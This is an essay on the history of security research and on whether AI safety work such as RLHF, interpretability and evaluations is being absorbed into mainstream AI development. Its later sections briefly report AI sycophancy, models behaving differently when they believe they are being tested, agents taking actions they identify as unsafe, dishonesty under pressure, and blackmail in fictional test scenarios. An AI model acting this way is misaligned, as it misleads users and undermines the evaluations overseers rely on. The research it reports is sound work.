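Demir, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Four decades of security and privacy research*, analysed 13,134 full papers that eleven security conferences published between 1980 and 2023. They chose conferences with one of the top two grades in CORE, a ranking of computer science venues, and left out journals and cryptography conferences. They sorted the papers with a topic model, a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning and then groups papers with similar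 numbers. They trained about 12,000 versions with different settings and picked one with 100 topics. When they checked a sample by hand, about 85 per cent of the papers fitted the topic the model gave them.

The eleven security conferences published 19 papers in 1980, when only one of them existed, and 1,548 in 2023. New conferences account for part of the increase. After allowing for the number of conferences, output grew by about 1 per cent a year up to 2003, 7 per cent a year over the next decade and almost 12 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023, a rate at which a conference roughly triples in size in ten years. Security's share of computer science may still have fallen, because other subjects grew too. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, accepted roughly eight times as many papers in 2023 as in 2014.

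Demir and colleagues also found that the number of topics rose from 5 in the 1980s to 100 in the decade up to 2023. They take this as a sign of growing breadth, which is probably right, but the count is weak evidence for it. The 1980s count couldn't exceed 19, because the sample has only 19 papers from that decade. No later count could exceed 100, because they chose a model with 100 topics over the runner-up, which had 127.

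The decline of dominant topics is better evidence. In most of the first 26 years, the largest topic was secure databases, intrusion detection or the analysis of cryptographic protocols. In 2023 it was side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a processor's timing or power use. They were the topic of 78 papers, about 5 per cent of the total.

The counts for individual conferences are unreliable. A table lists 2,405 papers for CCS, a large conference run by the computing society ACM, and 1,759 for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, while the text gives 2,544 and 1,264. The table's figures also add up to 13,227, not 13,134. This difference of less than 1 per cent doesn't affect the overall trend, but comparing one conference with another would be unwise.

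### What faded and what replaced it

Demir and colleagues fitted a straight line to the yearly number of papers on each topic. The slope shows how much that number rose or fell per year, on average.

| Topic | Period | Change in papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted systems | 1980–1991 | +1.8 |
| Secure databases | 1992–2003 | −0.7 |
| Android apps | 2009–2013 | +7.8 |
| Trusted systems | 2014–2023 | −2.2 |
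| TLS | 2019–2023 | −1.4 |
| Privacy practices and data protection law | 2019–2023 | +10.2 |
| Attacks on neural networks | 2019–2023 | +10.7 |

Trusted systems are computers whose designers try to guarantee that the machines enforce their security rules, an aim that goes back to Anderson's reference monitor. Demir and colleagues think that research on trusted systems and TLS declined because the topics matured, with standards bodies and companies taking over once researchers had done the foundational work. This explanation fits TLS, whose designers had invited researchers to attack version 1.3 before its release, but it fits trusted systems less well because few companies ever bought the high-security operating systems that came out of the research. Researchers may also leave a topic because the problem has disappeared, as happened with secure quality of service on the public Internet, or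 because they have run out of ideas, and the decline looks the same whatever the cause.

Machine-learning security grew the most. Demir and colleagues grouped several topics under this heading, including attacks on neural networks and the security of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. The total rose from 68 papers in 2020 to 173 in 2023, about 11 per cent of that year's papers and more than any other area. Security researchers had moved to Android phones in much the same way ten years earlier. In both cases the technology was new, but researchers still asked what an attacker could make it do. People who had studied only one technology could not have moved so easily. Old subjects can also return. Access control was the largest topic in 1981 and again in 2007.

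More papers do not necessarily mean more useful work or a healthier field. Security researchers published 396 papers on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, in the decade up to 2023. Demir and colleagues point out that blockchains never mattered much outside cryptocurrencies, and they blame the enthusiasm on competition for grants and prestige. Their criticism is fair but a little harsh, since thefts like the one from Celer Bridge's customers show that cryptocurrencies themselves need protecting.

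### Security papers at other conferences

Demir and colleagues' figures rule out a shrinking field, but their sample of security conferences can't show how much security work other fields have taken on. In 2018, Ralf Jung and colleagues went to POPL, a conference on programming languages, to present a proof that the core rules of Rust prevent memory errors. Robert Lychev and colleagues chose SIGCOMM, a networking conference, for their study of what BGPsec would achieve if only some networks adopted it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where they showed that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. None of these papers is in the sample. If other fields had absorbed a lot of research from the security conferences, it would have gone to places like these, and only a count of their security papers could show how much.

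*Information Security* (Olijnyk, 2014) analysed 58,908 records from 1972 to 2014 in Scopus, a database that covers journals and conferences in many subjects. That is more than four times as many records as Demir and colleagues had, although the data stop nine years earlier. Many of these publications were probably minor, but the difference in size suggests that most security research appears outside the leading security conferences. Output rose steadily until 2001 and exponentially over the following decade. Most of it came from computer science and engineering. The research had two main parts, one technical and the other about people and organisations, such as how companies manage security.

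Careers in the smaller sample also suggest that researchers move freely in and out of the field. Demir and colleagues report that the researchers they studied published for 13 years on average, but for only 2 years at the eleven conferences. At least half published there in only one year. Some were doctoral students who then left research, and others worked mostly on other subjects.

Security research seems to have grown into a loose collection of specialisms whose members still sometimes work together. Cryptographers have had their own conferences since the early 1980s, and privacy researchers since about 2000. Yet chains of co-authorship connect 99.99 per cent of the authors in the sample and their collaborators. That figure is weaker evidence of unity than it seems, because one person who has worked with two groups is enough to connect them.

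### Three names in fifty years

The most common name for the field also changed twice. Veale and Brown (2020) report in *Cybersecurity* that "computer security" was the most common term in Google's collection of scanned books from 1974 until 1997, when "information security" overtook it. "Cybersecurity" became the most common in 2015.

The term "computer security" suited a time when many people shared one large machine and the danger was another user. "Information security" shifted attention from the machine to the data, which might be on a laptop, a backup tape or a sheet of paper. That brought in managers, who decide which employees may see which files. The term fits badly when something other than data is at risk. For example, an attacker who opens the valves at a chemical plant endangers the people living nearby more than the company's records.

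"Cybersecurity" covers such attacks, along with national defence and the harm that people do to each other through computers. Veale and Brown mention abusive partners, who often have legitimate access to the victim's devices and can therefore pass a password check. Designers rarely plan for them, although the malicious user in Anderson's 1972 study also had a legitimate account.

Andrea Matwyshyn, a law professor quoted by Veale and Brown, called the newest name Washington's rebranding of what Silicon Valley had always called "infosec" or just "security". She also objected that it seems to limit the subject to code connected to the Internet, leaving out physical security and the tricking of employees over the phone. Veale and Brown add that academics helped spread the name when they applied for government money. The new name therefore partly reflected a new audience in government.

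The content changed as well. Demir and colleagues looked at which words tend to appear near "security" in the abstracts of papers. "Computer" and "kernel", the core of an operating system, dropped out after 1999, while "protocol" has appeared ever since. "Privacy" has often appeared since 2014. Veale and Brown expect people eventually to take the "cyber" part for granted and just talk about the safety and security of devices. The term "computer security" has been falling out of use since 2010.

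### An opponent in common

Even if the field's name and technologies have changed, a cipher designer and someone who studies abusive partners are usually seen as part of it because both deal with an opponent. In 2017 the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and two other professional bodies published joint guidelines for university degrees in cybersecurity. The guidelines define cybersecurity as a computing-based discipline that uses technology, people, information and processes to keep operations reliable "in the context of adversaries". They include adversarial thinking among the ideas that should run through the whole degree.

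An opponent matters because it changes the mathematics of failure. Suppose a hospital keeps two copies of its records, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or one in ten thousand. But someone who steals an administrator's password can delete both copies in one afternoon. The failures are then no longer independent, so the multiplication gives the wrong answer. A reliability engineer can estimate how often disks break from past records, while a security engineer has to consider what an intelligent person would do after learning about the second copy.

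Ross Anderson, whom Veale and Brown quote, defined security engineering more broadly, as building systems to remain dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". That definition includes the hospital's broken disk and flooded basement. The Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK) is a reference work first completed in 2019 by a team led by the University of Bristol, with British government funding. Since 2021 it has had 21 knowledge areas, from cryptography and hardware to law and human behaviour. Its definition of cyber security covers both attacks and accidental harm from failing to follow security procedures.

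The wider definitions make practical sense, because a hospital needs its records back whatever happened to them. But they make it harder to separate security from ordinary reliability. The 21 areas share few methods, and without an attacker it would be hard to explain why a chapter on criminal markets belongs in the same book as one on digital signatures.

### How the National Science Foundation draws the line

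Funding agencies have to decide where a field ends because they must accept some proposals and reject others. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computing research, has run security programmes under a series of names.

| From about | Programme |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Trusted Computing |
| 2004 | Cyber Trust |
| 2009 | Trustworthy Computing |
| 2012 | Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) |
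| December 2024 | Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0) |

*Trusted Computing (TC)*, NSF's page for its 2001 programme, gives the programme's aim as providing "trustworthiness and information security on a National scale". NSF's Cyber Trust programme later took over its topics and those of a separate programme on the security of data and applications. In 2004, NSF told applicants that work mainly about resisting malicious acts belonged in Cyber Trust, while work on making power grids or communications dependable in general, without a particular focus on malice, belonged elsewhere.

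NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* keeps almost the same rule twenty years later. It sends reliability research to other programmes if no malicious or deceptive threat is involved. It also suggests that proposals on well-understood security problems in a particular domain, such as health, may be better suited to that domain's own programmes. This second rule comes close to a funding policy for absorption. Protecting a new kind of medical device is a problem for security research until the problem is well understood, and then it becomes part of research on health technology. NSF prefers to spend its security money on principles that apply to many kinds of system and on defences against attackers who adapt.

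NSF funding for security research has grown much less than the number of papers. Cyber Trust began with about $30 million a year, or roughly $50 million in 2024 prices, and NSF planned to spend $60 million on SaTC 2.0, while the average security conference in Demir and colleagues' sample grew roughly sixfold. Companies, armed forces and other governments, especially China's, must have paid for much of the difference. SaTC has still supported many people, with more than 3,800 awards by its tenth year.

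NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) programme has been less settled recently. NSF's Engineering Directorate took part in the previous round but did not join SaTC 2.0, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' *Funding Opportunity* (2024). In July 2025 NSF stopped accepting education proposals under SaTC and pointed applicants to other programmes, including one that combines cybersecurity with AI. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* also proposed cutting its computing directorate's budget from $989 million to $346 million.

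Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that legislators gave NSF as a whole $8.75 billion for 2026, when the White House had asked for $3.9 billion. The White House asked for about $4 billion for 2027. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $655 million for AI and $231 million for quantum information science. SaTC appears in its list of abbreviations, under the name NSF replaced in 2024, but has no chapter of its own.

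These requests threatened nearly every science that NSF supports, so they are poor evidence that officials think security has been absorbed into other subjects. The federal government still classifies security both as a subject of its own and as part of others. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists cybersecurity and privacy as one of twelve areas of federal computing research. Officials added privacy to the area's name for 2019, according to NITRD, the programme that coordinates this research. Security also appears in the descriptions of the areas for communication networks and AI.

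### Is security research a science?

Having a common opponent does not give security researchers a common method, and some researchers doubt that the field has a sound one. In 2017 Cormac Herley of Microsoft and Paul van Oorschot of Carleton University argued that security researchers had failed to learn lessons that other sciences had learned long ago.

One of their complaints was that researchers confuse proofs with observations. A proof shows that a mathematical model of a protocol resists certain attacks, but a real program may not match the model, as OpenSSL's missing length check had shown.

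They also complained about claims that no evidence could refute. Let $A$ be the set of all possible attacks. A system $s$ is secure if

$$\text{for every } a \in A,\ a \text{ fails against } s$$

One successful attack disproves the claim that a system is secure, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, as Anderson noted of tiger teams in 1972. Suppose an expert says that a company *must* make its staff change their passwords every 90 days to be secure. Nobody can refute this, even if the rule is useless, because they would have to find a company that is secure without it, and nobody can prove that a company is secure. Rules like this can accumulate for decades, taking up employees' time and irritating them.

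Jonathan Spring, Tyler Moore and David Pym replied in the same year that security research already is a science, and that its critics had an outdated idea of science. They examined five common complaints: that experiments are impossible, that results can't be reproduced, that there are no laws of nature, that researchers lack a common language, and that the work is only engineering. They argued that most of these rest on a view of science that philosophers have largely abandoned, in which researchers deduce predictions from universal laws and test them in controlled experiments. Biologists often explain a disease by describing the mechanism that produces it, without any universal law. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, so they make careful observations. Security researchers can likewise study how a worm spreads or how a criminal group makes its money.

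The rule that users must change their passwords regularly shows what each side gets right. Researchers can't test whether the rule is *necessary* for security, as Herley and van Oorschot would point out, but they can test whether it makes an attacker's work harder. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter examined the old passwords of thousands of accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. For about 17 per cent of the accounts, someone who knew the previous password could guess the next one in fewer than five attempts, because people made small changes such as raising a number by one. In 2017 NIST advised organisations to stop requiring regular changes. A study could therefore undermine the rule, but only after someone had replaced the vague claim that it was necessary with one that evidence could contradict.

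Spring and colleagues have the better case on whether security research can be scientific, but Herley and van Oorschot seem right that much of its advice has not been scientific. Neither side found a theory or method that all security researchers use, though Spring and colleagues thought the field didn't need one. They argued that specialists with different methods can check and limit one another's explanations, as chemists and physiologists do in medicine. This suits a field whose members also work in law, hardware and psychology, but it leaves them without a common method to hold the field together.

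### After the buggy whip

Eugene Spafford of Purdue University, who published one of the first detailed analyses of the 1988 worm, expects the field to keep growing. In *After the Buggy Whip*, a 2026 post for CERIAS, the university's security research centre, he argues that new technologies reshape fields without ending them. Cars put New York's stables and whip makers out of business, but transport grew and created jobs in road building, car repair and insurance. The number of programmers grew after high-level programming languages arrived, although these were supposed to make programmers unnecessary. Companies that moved to cloud computing often needed more technical staff, with different skills.

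Spafford thinks that AI will first disrupt the security work that exists because something else is broken. His main example is penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to break into their systems, as the tiger teams once did. He expects more work in six other areas, including digital forensics, formal verification and defences against the manipulation of people. He is confident that security architecture needs human judgement, but this depends on limits of AI that may not last. His forecast for the whole field depends on his historical argument.

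Spafford's argument suffers from selection bias. All his examples end in growth, and he leaves out technologies that ended in decline. He also decides how broadly to describe each field after he knows what happened to it.

| Change | What ended or shrank | What survived, described more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Stables, carriage making, buggy whips | Transport |
| Telephone and radio | Morse telegraphy | Telecommunications |
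| Digital cameras | Making and developing film | Photography |
| Digital computers | Analogue computing | Simulation |

Spafford acknowledges that the stables closed, but he treats stable work as a job and transport as the field. A stable owner in 1900 could reasonably have said that horses were the field. Whether a field counts as having survived depends on how broadly it is described, so a fair test would have to fix the description in advance.

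The history of security research allows a rough version of such a test because Demir and colleagues modeled the whole period with one set of topics. Secure databases were the largest topic in 11 of the first 26 years and then declined. Research on trusted systems shrank too. The IEEE symposium where much of this work appeared is still one of the field's leading conferences. Individual topics can therefore fade while the field grows, which supports Spafford's forecast for cybersecurity, but a researcher who has spent twenty years on one topic may still see it decline.

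His examples are also mostly about jobs and industries, and a research field can develop differently. Analogue computers, which represented quantities as voltages, had their own international association from the mid-1950s. Digital machines gradually replaced them, and in 1976 the members renamed the association the International Association for Mathematics and Computers in Simulation. It still exists, although hardly anyone builds the machines it was founded to promote. Security researchers also changed their field's name, but they still study people who deliberately misuse computers, the threat that worried Ware's group in 1970.

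## Is AI safety research being absorbed into ordinary AI development?

AI safety already has one success like that of Web encryption. In 2017, researchers worried about misalignment proposed training a program on people's judgements of its behaviour, a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Within about six years it was a normal step in making a chatbot, and companies used it mainly because customers preferred the results.

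### From video clips to chatbots

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a formula gives it a numerical reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In a video game the reward can be the score, but nobody can write a formula for a clean table. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no crumbs could earn the reward by facing the wall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this difficulty to wider worries about misalignment and proposed learning the reward from people instead.

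Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a program playing a video game or controlling a simulated robot, and chose the clip they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score $r$ that would predict these choices. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

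Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent, chance that the contractor will choose A. If the contractor does choose A, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the contractor chooses B, training moves them closer together by nearly three times as much, because the prediction was further off.

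Meanwhile, the program trained to earn high scores from the reward model. Contractors had to keep judging new clips, because otherwise the program could exploit the reward model's mistakes. But they judged less than 1 per cent of what the program did, and about an hour of one person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model, meaning a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, not to follow instructions. When the researchers asked the original GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories.

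They first trained GPT-3 on answers that about 40 contractors had written. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of many other prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on every pair in each ranking, using the same preference formula. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that the first step had produced. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the training maximised the average of

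$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers and may give absurdly high scores to text unlike any of them. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 and an answer scores 2, but the model in training is a hundred times as likely as the original to give it. The penalty is 0.2 × ln 100, or 0.92, which leaves 1.08. An answer that scores 1.5 and is as likely as it was originally has no penalty, so its total is higher.

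In 85 per cent of comparisons, the contractors preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The reinforcement learning took under 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues stressed that a safety technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning a loss of performance elsewhere, might never be adopted, and that RLHF's tax was low.

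The alignment tax was negative for most commercial purposes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in much the same way, and its competitors followed. As with Web encryption, a company that used RLHF benefited at once, even if no other company did, so no regulator or large buyer had to require it.

### A method, a problem and a name

When people say that a safety topic has been absorbed, they may mean that engineers everywhere use its methods, that its problem is solved, or that its name has gone out of use. Any of these can happen without the others.

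| | Is the method in general use? | Is the problem solved? | Has the name gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | Yes | Largely, for eavesdropping on the way | No |
| Secure quality of service on the public Internet | No | No, but nobody sells the reservations it was to protect | Yes |
| RLHF | Yes | No | No, but few people still treat it as a safety topic |

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that RLHF had left problems unsolved. Their model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. It was also aligned with a particular group of people, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

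A deeper problem is that the reward model predicts what people will approve of, and people sometimes approve of flattery or confident mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it agreed with users too readily. The company thought that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. The problem should also get worse as models take on work that people can't check, such as a long program with one hidden flaw. OpenAI had done the most to make RLHF routine, but it gave this concern as its reason for starting a new research team in 2023, so it did not think RLHF had solved alignment.

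Searches of the titles and abstracts of preprints, papers that researchers post online before formal review, give a rough idea of how RLHF spread.

| Year | RLHF and related terms | Mechanistic interpretability and related terms | AI safety as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

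These figures measure how many researchers use certain words. The 2017 paper used the phrase "human preferences", so a search for the later name misses the start of this research. The search also includes newer techniques that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The columns come from separate searches and overlap, so they can't be added. Hand-collected timelines can miss later work. One list of 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to mid-2026 contains nothing on reward modelling after 2017, although thousands of papers followed. Such a list depends on what its compiler noticed and recorded, and recent years are easier to document than early ones.

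Even so, wording alone cannot explain a seventyfold rise. Security researchers, by contrast, published less about TLS as it matured. Part of the difference is that the RLHF search covers all of machine learning. But researchers would probably not need to write nearly 1,800 papers a year about a method that worked as well as TLS.

### Interpretability and evaluations

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, and its mechanistic branch tries to work out which internal parts produce which behaviour. Some of this research is now used in product development. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, and used it to audit a model before release. The text suggested that the model believed it was being tested in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts but in under 1 per cent of real conversations, which is relevant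 to how far the benchmarks can be trusted. The start-up Goodfire raised $50 million from investors for interpretability, when itemised grants for the subject had come to only about $1 million.

Engineers have adopted a few interpretability tools, but the field's original problem, how to understand a network well enough to verify its aims, is still open. Some of the main sponsors of this work doubt the approach. Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work in late 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

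Evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, have become ordinary work at large AI companies, much like testing software before a release. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), describes shared systems that run many tests in parallel and record their cost. It also notes that several widely cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after outsiders checked them.

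Deciding what the tests should measure has not become routine. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 benchmarks and found that 79 per cent reduced safety to passing or failing, without regard to severity. On such a test, a rude reply and working instructions for making a poison can each count as one failure. The review recommends that AI researchers multiply the severity of a harm by its likelihood, as a safety engineer at a chemical plant would. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 40 benchmarks and found that they covered many risks with immature methods. Several still gave consistent results, showing that agents can identify an action as unsafe and still take it, and that adding safety instructions to the prompt reduces unsafe behaviour only a little.

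### Do more capable models become safer?

Ordinary progress in AI could also fix a safety problem without anyone working on that problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often safety benchmarks measure something that ordinary progress improves anyway. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting such progress as an advance in safety.

They began with a table $B$ of scores, with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. After putting the columns on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the tests, $w$, along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its weighted total,

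$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij} w_j$$

This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the models. The researchers scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings have the same order, zero means they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

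| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers in conversation are of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less preference for stereotypes | 29% |
| Human jailbreaks | It withstands prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31% |
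| Sycophancy | It does not repeat the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

General ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the first three safety benchmarks in the table were no more distinct from general ability than a typical ability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they studied had this fault. They advised safety researchers to leave the problems that ordinary progress will solve and concentrate on those that will remain or get worse. The MT-Bench result also helps to explain why companies adopted RLHF so readily, since training a model to please people was hard to distinguish from making it better in general.

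The test has limits. Ren and colleagues pointed out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. When the correlation is high, capability may not be the cause of the safety, because the companies with the most computing power may also have done the most safety training. And a patient who gets a true answer about a drug benefits whatever led the model to give it. The result also depends on the measure used. Calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, correlated with accuracy across language models at 95.5 per cent on one common measure and at only 20.1 per cent on another.

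The models of 2024 are out of date, but later research has found similar gaps. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy by asking models factual questions and then pressuring them to contradict their own answers. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 87 per cent) but less honest (−60 per cent).

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate a phone for the user. A model can look safe because it fails to do anything, so the researchers looked only at cases where it took a relevant action. In those cases, general ability correlated only weakly with choosing a safe action (0.24, where 1 is perfect). Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored almost the same on ordinary tasks, at 53.0 and 52.8 per cent, but Claude chose safely 88.0 per cent of the time and MobileAgent 31.4 per cent.

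*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply abstract human rights to particular lives, gives much the same result for newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with all such figures. The paper reports results from several agent-safety benchmarks, run on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in stored records, and a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on its headline score. One correlation with general knowledge was 0.85 for the first nine models tested but 0.16 for twenty. Small samples can therefore mislead badly, and the phone study had only eight models. The paper also found that models with more academic knowledge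 tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, a correlation of −0.44.

Together, the results suggest that ordinary progress improves what models know about safety more reliably than how they behave. Ren and colleagues noticed this difference but warned against relying on it without measurement. *Beyond the Leaderboard* adds that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability more than general progress would predict. Somebody still has to do that training, so ordinary progress alone has not solved these problems.

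### The institutes drop the word "safety"

In 2025 two governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that the institute was turning from safety to national security.

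Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change, and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this. His concern about the models themselves is a concern about misalignment, although the institute's new name suggests human attackers. In July 2026 the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) still described the institute as the national body for research on both safety and security.

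The American change was sharper in tone. In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". The centre would test models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

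MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The centre's list of tasks partly supports both views. The centre kept the job of testing for dangerous abilities but was also given the job of promoting the industry it tests. Its emphasis on demonstrable risks also leaves less room for risks that nobody has yet demonstrated.

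Neither case is absorption of the kind that happened to RLHF, because no engineers elsewhere took over the institutes' work. The British decision on bias comes closest, since it moved that subject to another part of government. Like the term "cybersecurity", the new names partly reflect what politicians were willing to fund.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI started its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had worked on both RLHF papers. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both men left. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power.

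Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported a second case in February 2026. The team had seven employees and, despite its name, promoted the company's stated mission of making AI benefit everyone, so its end shows little about technical research. A third case is disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed the report, but OpenAI said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

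The clearest sign of absorption is OpenAI's merger of its safety and research departments under one vice-president. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the merger came as the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The merger could put safety researchers closer to the people who design the models, but it could also leave them reporting to a manager whose main task is to produce better models quickly. Microsoft kept its final security reviewers independent of the developers. Whether OpenAI's safety staff have similar independence depends on who can still delay a model, which an organisation chart may not show.

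### A growing field with its own institutions

Outside the companies, AI safety was expanding. People founded at least 24 AI safety organisations in 2024, the most for any year in the hand-collected record. Many were groups of one to five people working on a single subject such as interpretability or AI security. The record lists only seven founded in 2025, which may mean that fewer were being founded or that the record does not yet include the newest ones. Few organisations closed, but those that did included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, one of the oldest.

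Governments became major funders from about 2023. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, Canada promised C$50 million over five years and Australia A$29.9 million over four. Some of these sums are budgets rather than actual spending. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which the foundation also funds. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

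Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. He added up the staff of known organisations and teams, which leaves out many university researchers and engineers who do some safety work as part of another job. If absorption were well advanced, a count would need to include those people. The eleven-fold rise in safety preprints since 2021 is also hard to interpret, because some may come from researchers who adopted the vocabulary when it became fashionable.

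Transformer's account suggests that the field is, if anything, too separate. Its researchers have their own funders, training courses and online forums, and many live and work in the same few cities. Some academics who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover methods they could have read about. The separation lets researchers share results within days, but also means fewer outsiders check them. But computer science departments that once considered the subject eccentric now have plenty of students who want to study it. So the field has gained specialists, while universities and companies have taken up parts of its work.

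### Safety staff wherever AI is used

Some security practitioners argue that every organisation that uses AI needs its own safety staff, because many failures arise only once someone connects a model to real data and gives it permission to act. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort incoming patients. The developer can test the model in general, but only the hospital can find out that the assistant underrates chest pain in patients who describe it unusually, or that it has access to records it doesn't need. If these practitioners are right, most safety work might eventually happen outside the companies that train the models.

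Other industries already divide the work like this. Airlines have safety departments although they don't build aircraft. In 2011, after the financial crisis, US regulators told banks to have independent staff challenge the mathematical models the banks relied on, regardless of who had built them. The EU's AI Act likewise requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to monitor them, keep logs and assign people to oversee them, among other duties.

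In a 2025 survey by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the company Credo AI, about 77 per cent of organisations were working on AI governance, which suggests that something like this absorption is happening. But people who answer such a survey are likely to work at organisations that care about AI governance. About half of the governance staff were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments, so written policies may be spreading faster than the ability to test systems, as happened with security sections in RFCs.

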